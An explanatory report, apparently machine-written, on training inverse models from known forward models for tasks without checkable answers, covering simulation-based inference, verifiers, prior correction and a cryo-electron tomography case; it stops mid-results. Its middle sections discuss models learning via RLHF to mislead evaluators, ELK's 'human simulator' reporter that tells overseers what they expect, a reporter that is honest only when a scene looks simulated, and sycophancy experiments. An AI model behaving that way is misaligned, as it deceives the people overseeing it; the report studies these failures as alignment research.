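# Training AI on a known model of how observations are produced, for tasks where no one can check the answers

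## What does it mean to train on a known forward model instead of on labels?

Machine-learning systems usually learn from examples that people have labelled with the right answers. An algorithm adjusts the system until its outputs match the labels. Some training instead derives its signal from a process that people already understand, such as a microscope, a physics simulation or a program that checks proofs. A description of such a process, often a computer program, is called a forward model. It takes a hidden state (the quantity one wants to know but cannot observe directly, written *z*) and produces an observation (what the measurement process yields, written *x*) or a score. Running the process forwards is usually easier than reversing it. An inverse model is a system trained to estimate the hidden state from the observation.

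Training on a known forward model is useful for tasks that lack ground truth. Ground truth here means a correct answer for each case that someone knows independently of the system being tested. Where people can supply good labels, there is little reason to use this method.

### Tasks where approval is weak evidence

When people judge some tasks, their errors run in a consistent direction. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, examines a plan to hand alignment research (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) over to AI agents. It calls a task crisp if it has clear criteria of success, as proving a theorem does, and fuzzy if it has none. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet people label buses reliably. Hard-to-supervise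 fuzzy tasks are those that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves were supposed to travel. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. A system trained in 1880 to win the approval of leading physicists would have learned to assume the aether, because they would have marked that answer correct.

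Reviewers' approval on such a task is therefore no evidence that an answer is correct. Training for approval makes the problem worse, because reviewers penalise the mistakes they catch, which leaves the ones they tend to miss.

Experimental evidence of this in language models is weaker than it first appeared. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. Human approval rose by 9.4% on a reading-comprehension task under one reward and by 14.3% on programming, while correctness barely changed. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code. They reported in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward model scored answers about a story without seeing the story, and that passages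 were cut so short that 86–88% of examples no longer held enough information to answer the question. After they fixed those faults and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They re-ran only one setting, without human judges, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead. Their fix also worked because the judge could be shown the story, and a hard-to-supervise task has no such text.

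Ground truth can also be out of reach because obtaining it is dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues on the same institute's Alignment Team, compares this to medicine. Giving a patient an untested drug is informative but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not measure what matters. Similarly, nobody can safely release a possibly misaligned superintelligence to find out whether the research that produced it was sound.

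Bowkis and colleagues see two approaches. Scalable oversight tries to improve the judging, for instance by breaking a task into parts that people can assess. Generalisation means training on something easier to supervise and relying on the skill to carry over. Training on a forward model is a form of generalisation. So is the contrasting approach in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels.

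For generalisation, Bowkis and colleagues separate the true task, which the agent is meant to perform, from the training proxy, a related task that is easier to train for. In their example the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations. A case for generalisation then needs three claims:

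1. Performance on the proxy reliably indicates performance on the true task.
2. That link holds when the system moves from training to deployment.
3. The performance itself holds across the same move.

They worry less about the second and third, because developers can narrow the gap by continuing to train on data from deployment. The first remains unresolved, because testing it directly would require scoring the true task, which nobody can do. If the honesty evaluations fail to measure honesty, a model that predicts them perfectly may have learned nothing about honesty.

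*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) offers a partial solution. It expresses an intention as many separate requirements, each with its own loss, distribution of examples and threshold for acceptable performance. The developer trains on some requirements and tests on fresh ones. By the paper's simplest bound, the developer needs about 3,500 freshly drawn requirements to estimate, to within 0.1 and with 95% confidence, how far success in training overstates success across the whole population of requirements. But that population includes only the requirements that people managed to write down, and how to choose requirements that capture the intention remains an open question.

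With a forward model, the proxy task is to recover hidden states from simulated observations, and the true task is to recover them from real ones. The first claim, that success on the proxy carries over to the true task, then depends on whether the forward model matches the real process. People can investigate that process without knowing the answer to a particular case, for example by calibrating an instrument or reading a program. But an inverse model trained this way deserves no more trust than its forward model, just as Bowkis and colleagues observe that their honesty proxy is no better than the evaluations behind it.

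### The recipe

The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose hidden states, usually by drawing values of *z* at random from a prior, the distribution of hidden states that one assumes before seeing an observation.
2. Run the forward model on each *z* to get an *x*.
3. Keep the pairs (*z*, *x*). They are correct by construction, because *z* came first and *x* came out of it.
4. Train the inverse model to predict *z* from *x*.
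5. Give the inverse model a real *x*, whose *z* nobody knows, and take its estimate.

Scientists call one version of this simulation-based inference. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025) explain it with a thrown ball in *Simulation-Based Inference*. The hidden state is the angle of the throw and the observation is the distance. Their simulator includes a tailwind and some measurement error, so the same angle gives different distances on different throws. They draw 1,000 angles from a prior limited to 0–90 degrees, simulate one throw for each, and train a neural network on the pairs. For a distance of 13 metres, the network returns two clusters of angles, one low and one high, because either kind of throw could land there. This output estimates the posterior, the distribution of hidden states given an observation, under a stated prior and forward model.

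Because of its loss, the network learns to output a distribution rather than a single guess. For each pair, the loss is −log *q*(*z* | *x*), where *q*(*z* | *x*) is the probability the network gave to the hidden state *z* that produced *x*. The average loss is lowest when the network gives each angle a probability proportional to how often that angle occurs at the given distance.

*Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* (Remy, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) gives an equation that covers many scientific cases, which in this report's notation is *x* = *A*(*z*) + noise. For a medical scanner, *z* is an image of the patient's anatomy, *A* is a model of how the scanner takes measurements, and *x* is the raw data.

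The arithmetic is easiest to follow with only two hidden states. Suppose a sensor on a production line raises an alarm for 90% of faulty parts and 5% of sound ones. Those two rates are the forward model. Now make up 1,000 parts and let half of them be faulty, which is the prior. Ignoring random scatter, the synthetic cases come out like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 450 | 50 | 500 |
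| Sound | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Total | 475 | 525 | 1,000 |

Of the 475 alarms, 450 are true. If the system assigns probability *q* to a fault after every alarm, its total loss on those cases is −450 log *q* − 25 log(1 − *q*), which is smallest at *q* = 450/475. So without anyone inspecting a part, the system learns from these cases that an alarm means a 94.7% chance of a fault, and from the silent cases that silence means a 9.5% chance.

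The sensor example also shows what can go wrong. Misspecification is a difference between the assumed forward model and the process that produces the real observations, which would occur if the real sensor were worn and raised alarms for 12% of sound parts. Coverage is the degree to which the training cases include the conditions that arise in use. It would be poor if the sensor behaved differently in the cold but every synthetic case assumed a warm factory. A quantity is identifiable if no two different values of it would produce the same observations. If cracked parts and corroded parts both set off the alarm 90% of the time, the type of fault is not identifiable, and no amount of training will make it possible to tell a crack from corrosion. The 94.7% also depends on the fifty-fifty mix of parts, so it applies to a factory only if the factory resembles the made-up batch.

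Working systems follow the same pattern with much larger hidden states. Cryo-electron tomography produces three-dimensional images of frozen cells, in which researchers want to identify and locate proteins. Human annotations mostly cover the large, abundant proteins and leave out the small, rare ones that are hardest to find. In *The microscope is the mask*, Toader, Jamali and colleagues (2026) therefore place known protein structures in a simulated volume and apply a model of the microscope, so they know the position and identity of every protein. They do not know the exact settings of every real microscope, so they vary the simulated settings to cover the plausible range. For example, they set the maximum tilt of the specimen to 45, 50, 55 or 60 degrees.

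In mathematics, the forward model can be plain algebra. A first integral is a quantity that stays constant while a system of differential equations evolves, as energy does for a frictionless pendulum. Finding one for a given system is hard. *FISolver* (2026) starts from a chosen first integral, constructs a system that has it, and trains a model to recover the first integral from the system.

*Global Lyapunov functions* (2024) used the same trick earlier, for functions that certify a system as stable, and gives two warnings about it. Even if every training pair is correct, a problem built from its solution may reveal too much of that solution, so the model learns to undo the construction, which is easier than the intended task. Choosing solutions rather than problems also skews which problems appear in training, so the model may do poorly on problems that people arrive at in the ordinary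 way.

### Forms of forward model

A simulator computes what a given hidden state would look like to an instrument, or how a physical scene would unfold. A verifier is a program or model that accepts or rejects an answer, which provides a training reward. A specification is a formal statement of what a program or system must do, and a proof tool can check a candidate against it. A model of a human judge describes how a person gets from what happened to the feedback they give. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) discuss evaluators who praised a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. They propose treating that praise as feedback on grasping, because the evaluators believed they saw the hand grasp the ball. A researcher can also experiment on a subject model, which is the AI model that someone wants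 answers about. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) run a model on chosen text, record its internal activations, and train a second model to answer questions about those activations. The chosen text already determines the correct answers.

### Supplying answers and scoring them

These forms differ in how much they give the learner. Each run of a simulator yields a complete pair that includes the answer, whereas a verifier or a specification only judges an answer that someone has already proposed. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) defines verifying as checking whether a given candidate is a solution, and generating as finding one. Anyone with a verifier can in principle also generate, by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the difference between them is the amount of search required.

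Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the usual way to train language models with a verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes how it works. The model samples a group of responses to one question, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. A common training rule then calculates a weight for each response by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If the verifier accepts two of eight responses, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted response gets a weight of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6, and training makes responses like the accepted ones more likely. If the verifier rejects all eight, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, whereas a simulator would at least have provided the answer.

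In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models to write programs together with proofs that the programs meet a formal specification. A proof covers every input, including those nobody thought to test. But an untrained model fails at nearly every attempt, which is a common problem with formal specifications. The researchers therefore score a failed attempt by the weighted share of the proof's obligations it meets.

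One of their specifications is for a program that finds a value in a list. The program must return a position from zero to the length of the list, where returning the length means the value is absent. If the position is inside the list, the value must be there. In either case, no earlier position may hold the value. A specification is sound if it allows only intended behaviour and complete if it allows all intended behaviour. Without the rule about earlier positions, this specification would not be sound, because a program that always returns the length of the list would pass. If the specification required the position to be inside the list, it would not be complete, because it would rule out the correct response to a missing value.

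Verifiers make the same two kinds of error. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects, as when a checker that compares text marks "0.5" wrong because its key has "1/2". The most favourable case is a proof checker that accepts only valid proofs of a precisely stated theorem. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that the training criterion and the desired outcome coincide in this case.

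Many verifiers also need an answer key, so they can't be used when nobody knows the answer. A simulator can supply a key. In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026), a program generates mechanical scenes, simulates them and turns the results into questions with known answers, and a verifier scores the language model's attempts against those answers. *FISolver* also combines constructed training data with a checker, but it uses the checker after training. The model learns from constructed pairs, then proposes several first integrals for a new system, and the checker tests them one by one until it finds a correct one.

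## When does knowing the forward model justify trusting the result?

Bayes' rule gives the answer that an ideal inverse model would return for a real observation:

*p*(*z* | *x*) = *p*(*x* | *z*) × *p*(*z*) / *p*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x* | *z*) is the forward model, the probability of each observation *x* given a hidden state *z*, and *p*(*z*) is the prior. The last term, *p*(*x*), only rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one.

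A network trained on synthetic pairs approximates the same formula, but with the simulator's *p*(*x* | *z*) and whatever prior the developers drew from. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026) describes software for this kind of training, in which the loss falls as the network's probabilities get closer to those of the simulated cases. If either the prior or the simulator differs from its real counterpart, the trained network targets the wrong posterior, as *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) points out.

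The simulator's *p*(*x* | *z*) must therefore match the real process, and the training prior must match the real mix of cases, unless someone can correct for the difference. Bayes' rule does not establish whether the observation narrows down the hidden state at all, whether the model has learned the inverse or some other rule that gives the same answers on synthetic cases, or whether *z* is what people wanted to know.

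### The real process matches the forward model

The usual argument for expecting *p*(*x* | *z*) to stay the same when circumstances change is based on cause and effect. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) calls a prediction causal if it goes from cause to effect, and anticausal if it goes from effect to cause. Reading a handwritten digit is anticausal, because the writer's intention to write a 7 moves the hand that makes the image. An inverse model is also anticausal whenever the hidden state produces the observation.

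Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism leading from cause to effect carries no information about how often each cause occurs, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. Their example is splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin genetic messages. Genomes differ considerably between species, but the splicing machinery is plausibly much the same.

The reverse probability, *p*(*z* | *x*), is not stable in this way, because it depends on both the mechanism and the frequency of the causes. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate this with pneumonia. An outbreak doesn't change how the disease looks on an X-ray, but it makes a cough much stronger evidence of pneumonia. They call this label shift, meaning that the frequency of each label changes while *p*(*x* | *label*) does not. The rival assumption,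 covariate shift, is that *p*(*label* | *x*) stays fixed while the inputs change. A doctor who assumed this in an epidemic would underestimate how likely a coughing patient is to have pneumonia. So the forward model is worth carrying over to new conditions, but the answers of a network trained to invert it may need adjusting.

The evidence for this independence is indirect. If it holds, extra unlabelled inputs should be useless when the inputs are causes, since they carry no information about the mechanism, but may help when the inputs are effects (the anticausal case). Schölkopf and colleagues checked this against published results on predicting numerical quantities. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal data sets (*p* = 0.0156, the smallest value their test can give with seven data sets) and usually made little difference on the nine causal ones (*p* = 0.65). They sorted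 the data sets by their own judgement, but did so before the analysis. A later overview, *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), adds that many classifiers used in practice are anticausal.

The argument fails when something else affects both the hidden state and the observation. Suppose cold weather makes more parts crack and also makes the sensor from the earlier example more likely to raise a false alarm. Lipton and colleagues accept that neither label shift nor covariate shift describes such a case. Selecting data by the observation causes a similar failure. If the factory keeps only the parts that set off the alarm, then every sound part it keeps has set off a false alarm, and the 5% false-alarm rate no longer describes those parts.

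Independence of cause and mechanism also gives no reason to believe that a simulator matches the real process, and this limit matters more for synthetic training. The principle is a claim about one real process given different inputs. With the worn sensor, which raises alarms for 12% of sound parts, an alarm in a batch where half the parts are faulty means a fault with probability 88.2%. The network trained with a 5% false-alarm rate would still output 94.7%.

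The error can be harder to interpret when observations are richer. Kühmichel and colleagues compare trained networks with Markov chain Monte Carlo, an older method that computes the posterior separately for each observation. If that method converges, it returns the correct posterior for the assumed model, even if the model is poor. A network that receives an observation unlike anything in its simulations can deviate even from that posterior, and its output may not follow from Bayes' rule under any model. In that case, neither its estimate nor its stated uncertainty is meaningful. A later section covers ways to detect this.

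### The prior is right, or someone can correct it

The sensor example assumed that half the parts were faulty. Suppose instead that 1% are. Of 10,000 parts, 100 are faulty, and 90 of those trigger an alarm. Of the 9,900 sound parts, 495 also trigger one. So only 90 of the 585 alarms, or 15.4%, come from faulty parts. The sensor's error rates haven't changed, but a network trained on the batch with half its parts faulty still outputs a 94.7% probability of a fault when the alarm sounds.

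Nobody has to retrain the network to fix this. *PriorGuide* (2025) sets out the correction. Write *p*train(*z*) for the training prior and *q*(*z*) for the real one. Since both posteriors contain the same *p*(*x* | *z*), they differ only by the ratio of the priors:

*q*(*z* | *x*) ∝ [*q*(*z*) / *p*train(*z*)] × *p*train(*z* | *x*)

For the sensor, the ratio is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for a faulty part and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for a sound one. Multiplying the network's probabilities after an alarm, 0.947 and 0.053, by these ratios gives about 0.0189 and 0.1042. Dividing the first by their sum gives 15.4%, the correct probability that the part is faulty.

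When a hidden state has too many possible values to list, as an image does, the same correction can be made by drawing many samples from the network's posterior and weighting each by the ratio. *Spectra* (2026) notes that reweighting becomes inefficient when the new posterior concentrates where the original samples are sparse. If only ten of 10,000 samples fall in the region that the new prior favours, the corrected answer depends on those ten. For networks that generate samples by gradually removing noise, *PriorGuide* avoids this problem by steering the sampling itself. *Guidance for Prior Change via Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) trains a small additional estimator to do the steering, which avoids a further correction step that *PriorGuide* needs. Developers can also vary the prior during training and give the network the current prior as an input, an approach that Kühmichel and colleagues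 support in their software. Developers must then choose the family of priors in advance, and *Guidance for Prior Change* objects that real changes may fall outside it.

All of this assumes that someone knows the real prior. Lipton and colleagues show how to estimate it from observations with unknown hidden states. If a share π of parts is faulty, the sensor raises an alarm on a share 0.90π + 0.05(1 − π) of all parts. A factory that sees alarms on 5.85% of its parts can therefore calculate that 1% are faulty. In general, the method needs a classifier's confusion matrix, the table of how often it gives each answer for each true class. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, provided that the matrix is invertible, meaning that the equations have a single solution.

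Their experiments, on images of handwritten digits and small photographs, recovered the shifted frequencies well. But the researchers created the shifts by resampling the data, which guarantees that *p*(*x* | *label*) stays fixed. When it changes, the estimate of the prior is wrong too, so an error in the forward model can affect the result both directly and through the prior. Suppose the sensor's real false-alarm rate is 6%, but we assume it is 5%. With 1% of parts faulty, alarms occur on 6.84% of parts, and we would estimate a fault rate of about 2.2%, more than double the truth. We would then calculate a 28% probability that an alarm means a fault, when the true probability is 13%.

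Reweighting also cannot help with cases that were missing from training. The network in the thrown-ball example was trained only on angles between 0 and 90 degrees. If someone throws the ball backwards over their shoulder, the training prior for that angle is zero, so the ideal network gives it a probability of zero, which stays zero under any weight. *PriorGuide* therefore assumes that the new prior is zero wherever the old one was, and Lipton and colleagues require training examples of every class that can occur in use.

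This is a reason to simulate rare cases much more often than they really happen. Lipton and colleagues recommend equal numbers of each class when you can choose the training data but don't know what mix to expect. By that standard, it was sensible to train the network on the fifty-fifty batch of parts.

### The observation determines the answer

Suppose a sensor reports only the sum of two quantities, *z*₁ + *z*₂, and the report is 4. The hidden states (1, 3) and (2, 2) both produce exactly that report. Bayes' rule then gives

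*p*(1, 3 | 4) / *p*(2, 2 | 4) = *p*(1, 3) / *p*(2, 2)

because the forward model contributes the same factor to both and cancels out. Whatever the network answers about *z*₁ beyond what the sum implies, it learned from the mix of training cases.

Suppose both quantities vary independently, each following a bell curve of the same width. If the developers centre both curves on 2, the network's best estimate of *z*₁ is 2. If they centre them on 1 and 3, it is 1. The report is the same in both cases, and each estimate is correct for the prior the network was trained on. The network's range for *z*₁ is also about 0.71 times as wide as the prior's, because knowing the sum rules out some combinations. This narrowing can be mistaken for successful measurement, but taking the same reading a thousand times would not narrow the range any further.

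Some common checks would miss this. A network is calibrated if, over many cases, its 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time. Remy and colleagues point out that the prior itself passes a calibration check that averages over all observations. In the fifty-fifty batch, a network that made no use of the alarm and gave every part a 50% chance of a fault would pass, since half of the parts are faulty. Passing therefore shows that the stated uncertainty is right on average, but not that the observation contributed anything.

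Kühmichel and colleagues recommend checking recovery separately by simulating cases with known hidden states and measuring how close the estimates come to them. One still has to compare the result with the prior, because if every simulated *z*₁ lies between 1.9 and 2.1, an estimate of 2 is always within 0.1 of the true value, with or without a sensor.

Many observations together can also settle a question about the whole population when a single observation leaves the answer uncertain. One alarm does not prove that a part is faulty, but the alarm rate can be used to calculate the fault rate, as shown above. Schölkopf and colleagues show that this works exactly when the table of probabilities *p*(*x* | *z*) has full rank, so that no two mixes of hidden states produce the same mix of observations. This requires at least as many kinds of observation as kinds of hidden state. An on/off alarm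 therefore cannot determine the proportions of cracked, corroded and sound parts. For example, if it sounds for 90% of cracked parts, 50% of corroded ones and 5% of sound ones, a batch of only corroded parts triggers it half the time, and so does a batch that is 53% cracked and 47% sound.

The remedy is to use another instrument or ask a less ambitious question. When a classifier cannot tell certain classes apart, Lipton and colleagues suggest merging them, which gives up their separate frequencies but keeps the rest of the estimate accurate. Similarly, the sensor that reports 4 can still be used to measure the sum.

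### Training has produced the inverse, and not a rule that resembles it

If all the conditions so far held exactly and developers could train on unlimited synthetic cases, any network that reached the lowest possible loss would also be right in use, because training would have covered everything that occurs there. Actual training falls short of this ideal. Remy and colleagues note that the loss determines which solution is best but does not guarantee that training finds it, since training uses finite batches and can settle in a local optimum.

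A deeper problem is that two rules can agree on every training case but disagree on the cases met in use, when those differ from the training cases. The best-known analysis is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, an AI alignment research organisation. It concerns a system whose trainers can label only the easy cases. The paper describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor trained on past footage forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose forecast footage looks good to people.

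Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast the footage correctly, the predictor would have to represent the tampering somehow. So the researchers propose adding a reporter, another part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on scenes simple enough for them to be sure of the answer.

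Two different reporters would do perfectly in that training. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal description of the scene into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the forecast footage. People judge the simple scenes correctly, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. But when the predictor forecasts tampering that no person could detect, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the people who label the training scenes ever make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

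Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a version of this. Their example is a model that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. They call a model that predicts the evaluator's verdict an evaluation simulator, since the evaluator need not be human. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally under the training objective in all conditions is an evaluation simulator. They also prove that if the training labels are all correct but the evaluator would make mistakes on some other cases, such as code with a subtle flaw, a procedure that selects models only by how well they perform may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest model.

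The theorem shows what may happen, but not how likely it is. It also doesn't rule out procedures that prefer one capable model over another, for example by examining its internals. There is some reason to hope that ordinary training tends to favor the right model. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks learn simple rules first, and Burns and colleagues' finding that strong models correct some of their weaker supervisors' errors. It adds that this works less well for systematic errors, such as rewarding a model for agreeing with the user, because a simple rule reproduces those errors too.

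Christiano and colleagues first consider better training data. A person could secretly tamper with the camera and then label the scene, which would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer. It would not catch one that reasons as well as anyone can with human concepts, and that reporter would still miss tampering that relies on physics no human knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but explaining what a network has learned may cost far more than training the network did. The remaining proposals leave the data alone and add a preference for one kind of reporter. The Center then ran a contest, and according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, although most entries explored approaches that it had already considered. Each of the main ideas ran into a counterexample:

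| Proposal | Why it might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise complexity | A human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, while a translator needs only a dictionary | If the predictor is large enough, the dictionary is more complex than the model of a person |
| Penalise computing time | A translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out | Imitating a person may be cheap on the training cases, and translating from a huge predictor slow |
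| Penalise use of the predictor's last steps | The footage comes last, and a human simulator needs it | The predictor may establish that people will be fooled before it establishes whether a theft takes place |
| Penalise reporters that work with many predictors | A human simulator reads only the footage, so it works with almost any predictor | A human simulator can test for one particular predictor and give nonsense answers with all others |
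| Penalise inconsistent answers | A human simulator reports tampering in one scene and denies it in a nearly identical one where it is less visible | A reporter may learn to give whatever set of answers looks consistent to people |
| Require similar answers for similar internal states | A human simulator changes its answer abruptly once a robber's screen goes up too fast for the camera | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change with a large meaning |

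These counterexamples are imagined, and nobody has shown that real networks behave this way. The Center rejects a method if it can describe one plausible case in which the method fails, because it wants a method that still works for systems far more capable than people. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the counterexamples differ in strength. They say the one against penalising computing time leaves much more hope than the others, and that their argument against consistency checks is far from conclusive. In 2021 Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that the problem has a solution that works in the worst case.

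Training on a forward model removes one source of error, human mistakes in labeling, because the labels come from the simulator's own state. The simulator can include scenes in which the camera misleads every viewer and still label them correctly. Training on such scenes would penalize a human simulator, a reporter that gives the answer people would expect. Contestants proposed this approach, and the Alignment Research Center had two objections. First, building a wide range of sufficiently realistic simulations is very hard, and a predictor trained only on them would probably be worse than one trained on the real world. Second, if the predictor also learns from real data, a reporter that translates honestly in simulation need not do so outside it. For instance, a reporter could translate whenever a scene looks simulated and otherwise give the answer people would expect, without being penalized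 in training.

A small experiment by Harris and colleagues bears on how often such things happen. They trained a language model to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. When the answer was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for rejecting it and *s* for agreeing with it, where *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5. If *s* was evenly spread over that range, the average reward for agreeing was also 1, so training gave a model without information about *s* no incentive to favor truth over flattery. The researchers also gave some models a description of how easily the evaluator was swayed. In testing, they told these models that the evaluator could not be swayed at all, a setting outside the training range.

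On average, the false-positive rate, at which models agreed with wrong answers, fell from 47.9% without the descriptions to 21.6% with them, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. Six of the nine runs learned to follow the description, while three stayed as agreeable as they had been at the start. The Center had considered a similar idea, labelling feedback with the quality of the evaluator, and objected that a model could learn how feedback varies with the label and then behave badly for labels that training could never have produced. That did not happen in six of the nine runs, but the researchers could check every sum themselves, so the experiment does not test the case in which only the model knows the answer.

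### The simulator's *z* is what people want to know

Bayes' rule applies whatever *z* stands for. In Lipton and colleagues' pneumonia example, the label records whether a physician diagnosed pneumonia. A network that perfectly inverts the forward model will therefore predict diagnoses, and if physicians tend to overlook the disease in some group of patients, so will the network. The honesty evaluations in Bowkis and colleagues' example have the same problem.

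Simulators can have this problem too. Suppose "faulty" in the factory's synthetic cases means a crack longer than two millimetres, while customers care about whether the part will break within five years. Predicting breakage from cracks requires another set of probabilities. If 30% of cracked parts break in that time and 2% of the others do, then in the factory where 1% of parts are faulty, a part that sets off the alarm will break with probability 0.154 × 0.30 + 0.846 × 0.02, or about 6.3%. The 30% and the 2% have to come from following real parts for years. Even then, the calculation is right only if parts that set off the alarm break at the same rate as parts that don't, both among cracked parts and among the others.

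People who write a simulator by hand know what each variable is meant to represent, but they may not know this for a learned model. Christiano and colleagues call this problem ontology mismatch. In their mild example, a person thinks about where the diamond is, while the model represents what occupies each point in space, so one can find the diamond by checking every point. They worry more about models that predict well using internal quantities people wouldn't recognise, so that there might be no variable, or simple combination of variables, for "diamond". Friedl and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the model and its developers share the same variables, and they ask what an honest answer would be if the question didn't refer to anything the model represents. The problem also makes it less appealing to replace hand-written simulators with learned ones. A learned simulator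 may be more realistic, but people have to work out what its hidden states mean.

### What the forward model can settle by itself

Developers who have the program and a prior can check a lot without any real data. They can look for different hidden states that lead to the same observations, test the network on as many new simulated cases as they like, and see how much its answers change under another prior. Kühmichel and colleagues warn that passing a calibration check does not certify the network, although failing one does reveal a problem. Every such check also assumes that the program is right.

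Checking whether the program is right about the world requires measurement. A factory that suspected its sensor was worn could test it on 400 parts known to be sound. A false-alarm rate of 5% would produce about 20 alarms and a rate of 12% about 48, and chance would typically move those counts by only four to seven. Using the measured false-alarm rate, the factory could then estimate the fault rate from the alarms on ordinary parts.

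Such a test is harder to arrange for the rule that the network has learned, because the known cases are usually the easy ones, on which the competing rules agree. Some tasks avoid this difficulty because a reliable checker can test each answer in use. With a proof checker, or the checker that *FISolver* runs on its proposed first integrals, it does not matter what prior the model trained on or how it found its answer, as long as the checker tests the right thing. A simulator offers a weaker safeguard. One can feed the network's estimate back through it and compare the result with the real observation, but more than one estimate can match. For the sensor that reported 4, (1, 3) and (2, 2) would both pass.

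## Do models trained only on simulated data work on real data?

Some models trained only on simulated data work on real data, but the evidence is uneven. Testing this requires real observations with known answers. Two 2026 studies had them, one for protein images and the other for physics exam questions, and in both, a model trained on simulations did well on the real data. Researchers who lack such observations test on simulated data instead, and their results depend heavily on which simulator they use.

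### Proteins in real tomograms

Toader and colleagues call their protein-recognition model CARNIVAL. In cryo-electron tomography, a microscope takes pictures of a frozen specimen from a series of angles, and software combines them into a three-dimensional volume called a tomogram. The pictures are noisy because the operator has to keep the electron dose low to limit damage to the specimen. The microscope can also tilt the specimen only through a limited range of angles, so the tomogram lacks information from the remaining angles. Microscopists call this gap the missing wedge.

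The forward model is

*x* = Ψ(*s* + *b*; *θ*)

Here *s*, the hidden state, is a volume with proteins and membranes at known positions, *b* is a random crowd of smaller proteins like those that fill a real cell, and *θ* stands for the settings. Ψ has two stages. A measurement operator turns the volume into the tilted pictures that a microscope would record, complete with blur, radiation damage and noise. A reconstruction step then combines the pictures into a tomogram by a standard method. The program draws new settings for every simulated tomogram, including these:

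| Setting | Values drawn in training |
|---|---|
| Angle between one picture and the next | 2, 3 or 5 degrees |
| Defocus of the lens | 1 to 5 micrometres |
| Total electron dose | 80 to 120 electrons per square ångström |
| Noise | up to 25% of the contrast range of the untilted picture |
| Tilt of the noise towards coarse detail | none to strong (an exponent from 0 to 1.2) |
| Software correction for the lens | none, partial or full |

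The program makes six volumes from each simulated scene, three clean and three corrupted. One pair of scenes differs only in the background and microscope settings, and another differs only in the orientations of the proteins. Real data can't provide the clean volumes, because every real image was taken through a microscope.

The network converts each small region of a volume into a list of numbers, called an embedding. One part of the loss penalises differences between embeddings of the same place in different versions of the scene, which teaches the network to ignore the microscope's effects. Another part penalises differences between embeddings of the same protein in different places, which is possible because the simulator records where each protein is. A further term prevents the network from avoiding both penalties by giving every region the same embedding.

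Toader and colleagues regard the biology as the most obviously wrong part of their simulator, because it uses a fixed library of structures, crowds them together arbitrarily and has no real cellular context. The loss therefore never rewards the network for reproducing a simulated cell, and an error in the simulator matters only if it changes what survives the corruption.

The test used 121 real tomograms from a public competition, in which people had marked 15,226 proteins of five types. CARNIVAL was not retrained on real data. Performance was measured by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of proteins given a label that belong to that type) and recall (the fraction of proteins of that type that received the label). Averaged over the five types, CARNIVAL scored 0.90 and TomoTwin, an earlier model also trained on simulations, scored 0.86. On denoised versions of the same tomograms,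 the scores were 0.87 and 0.80, but this comparison puts TomoTwin at a disadvantage because its instructions call for tomograms without denoising.

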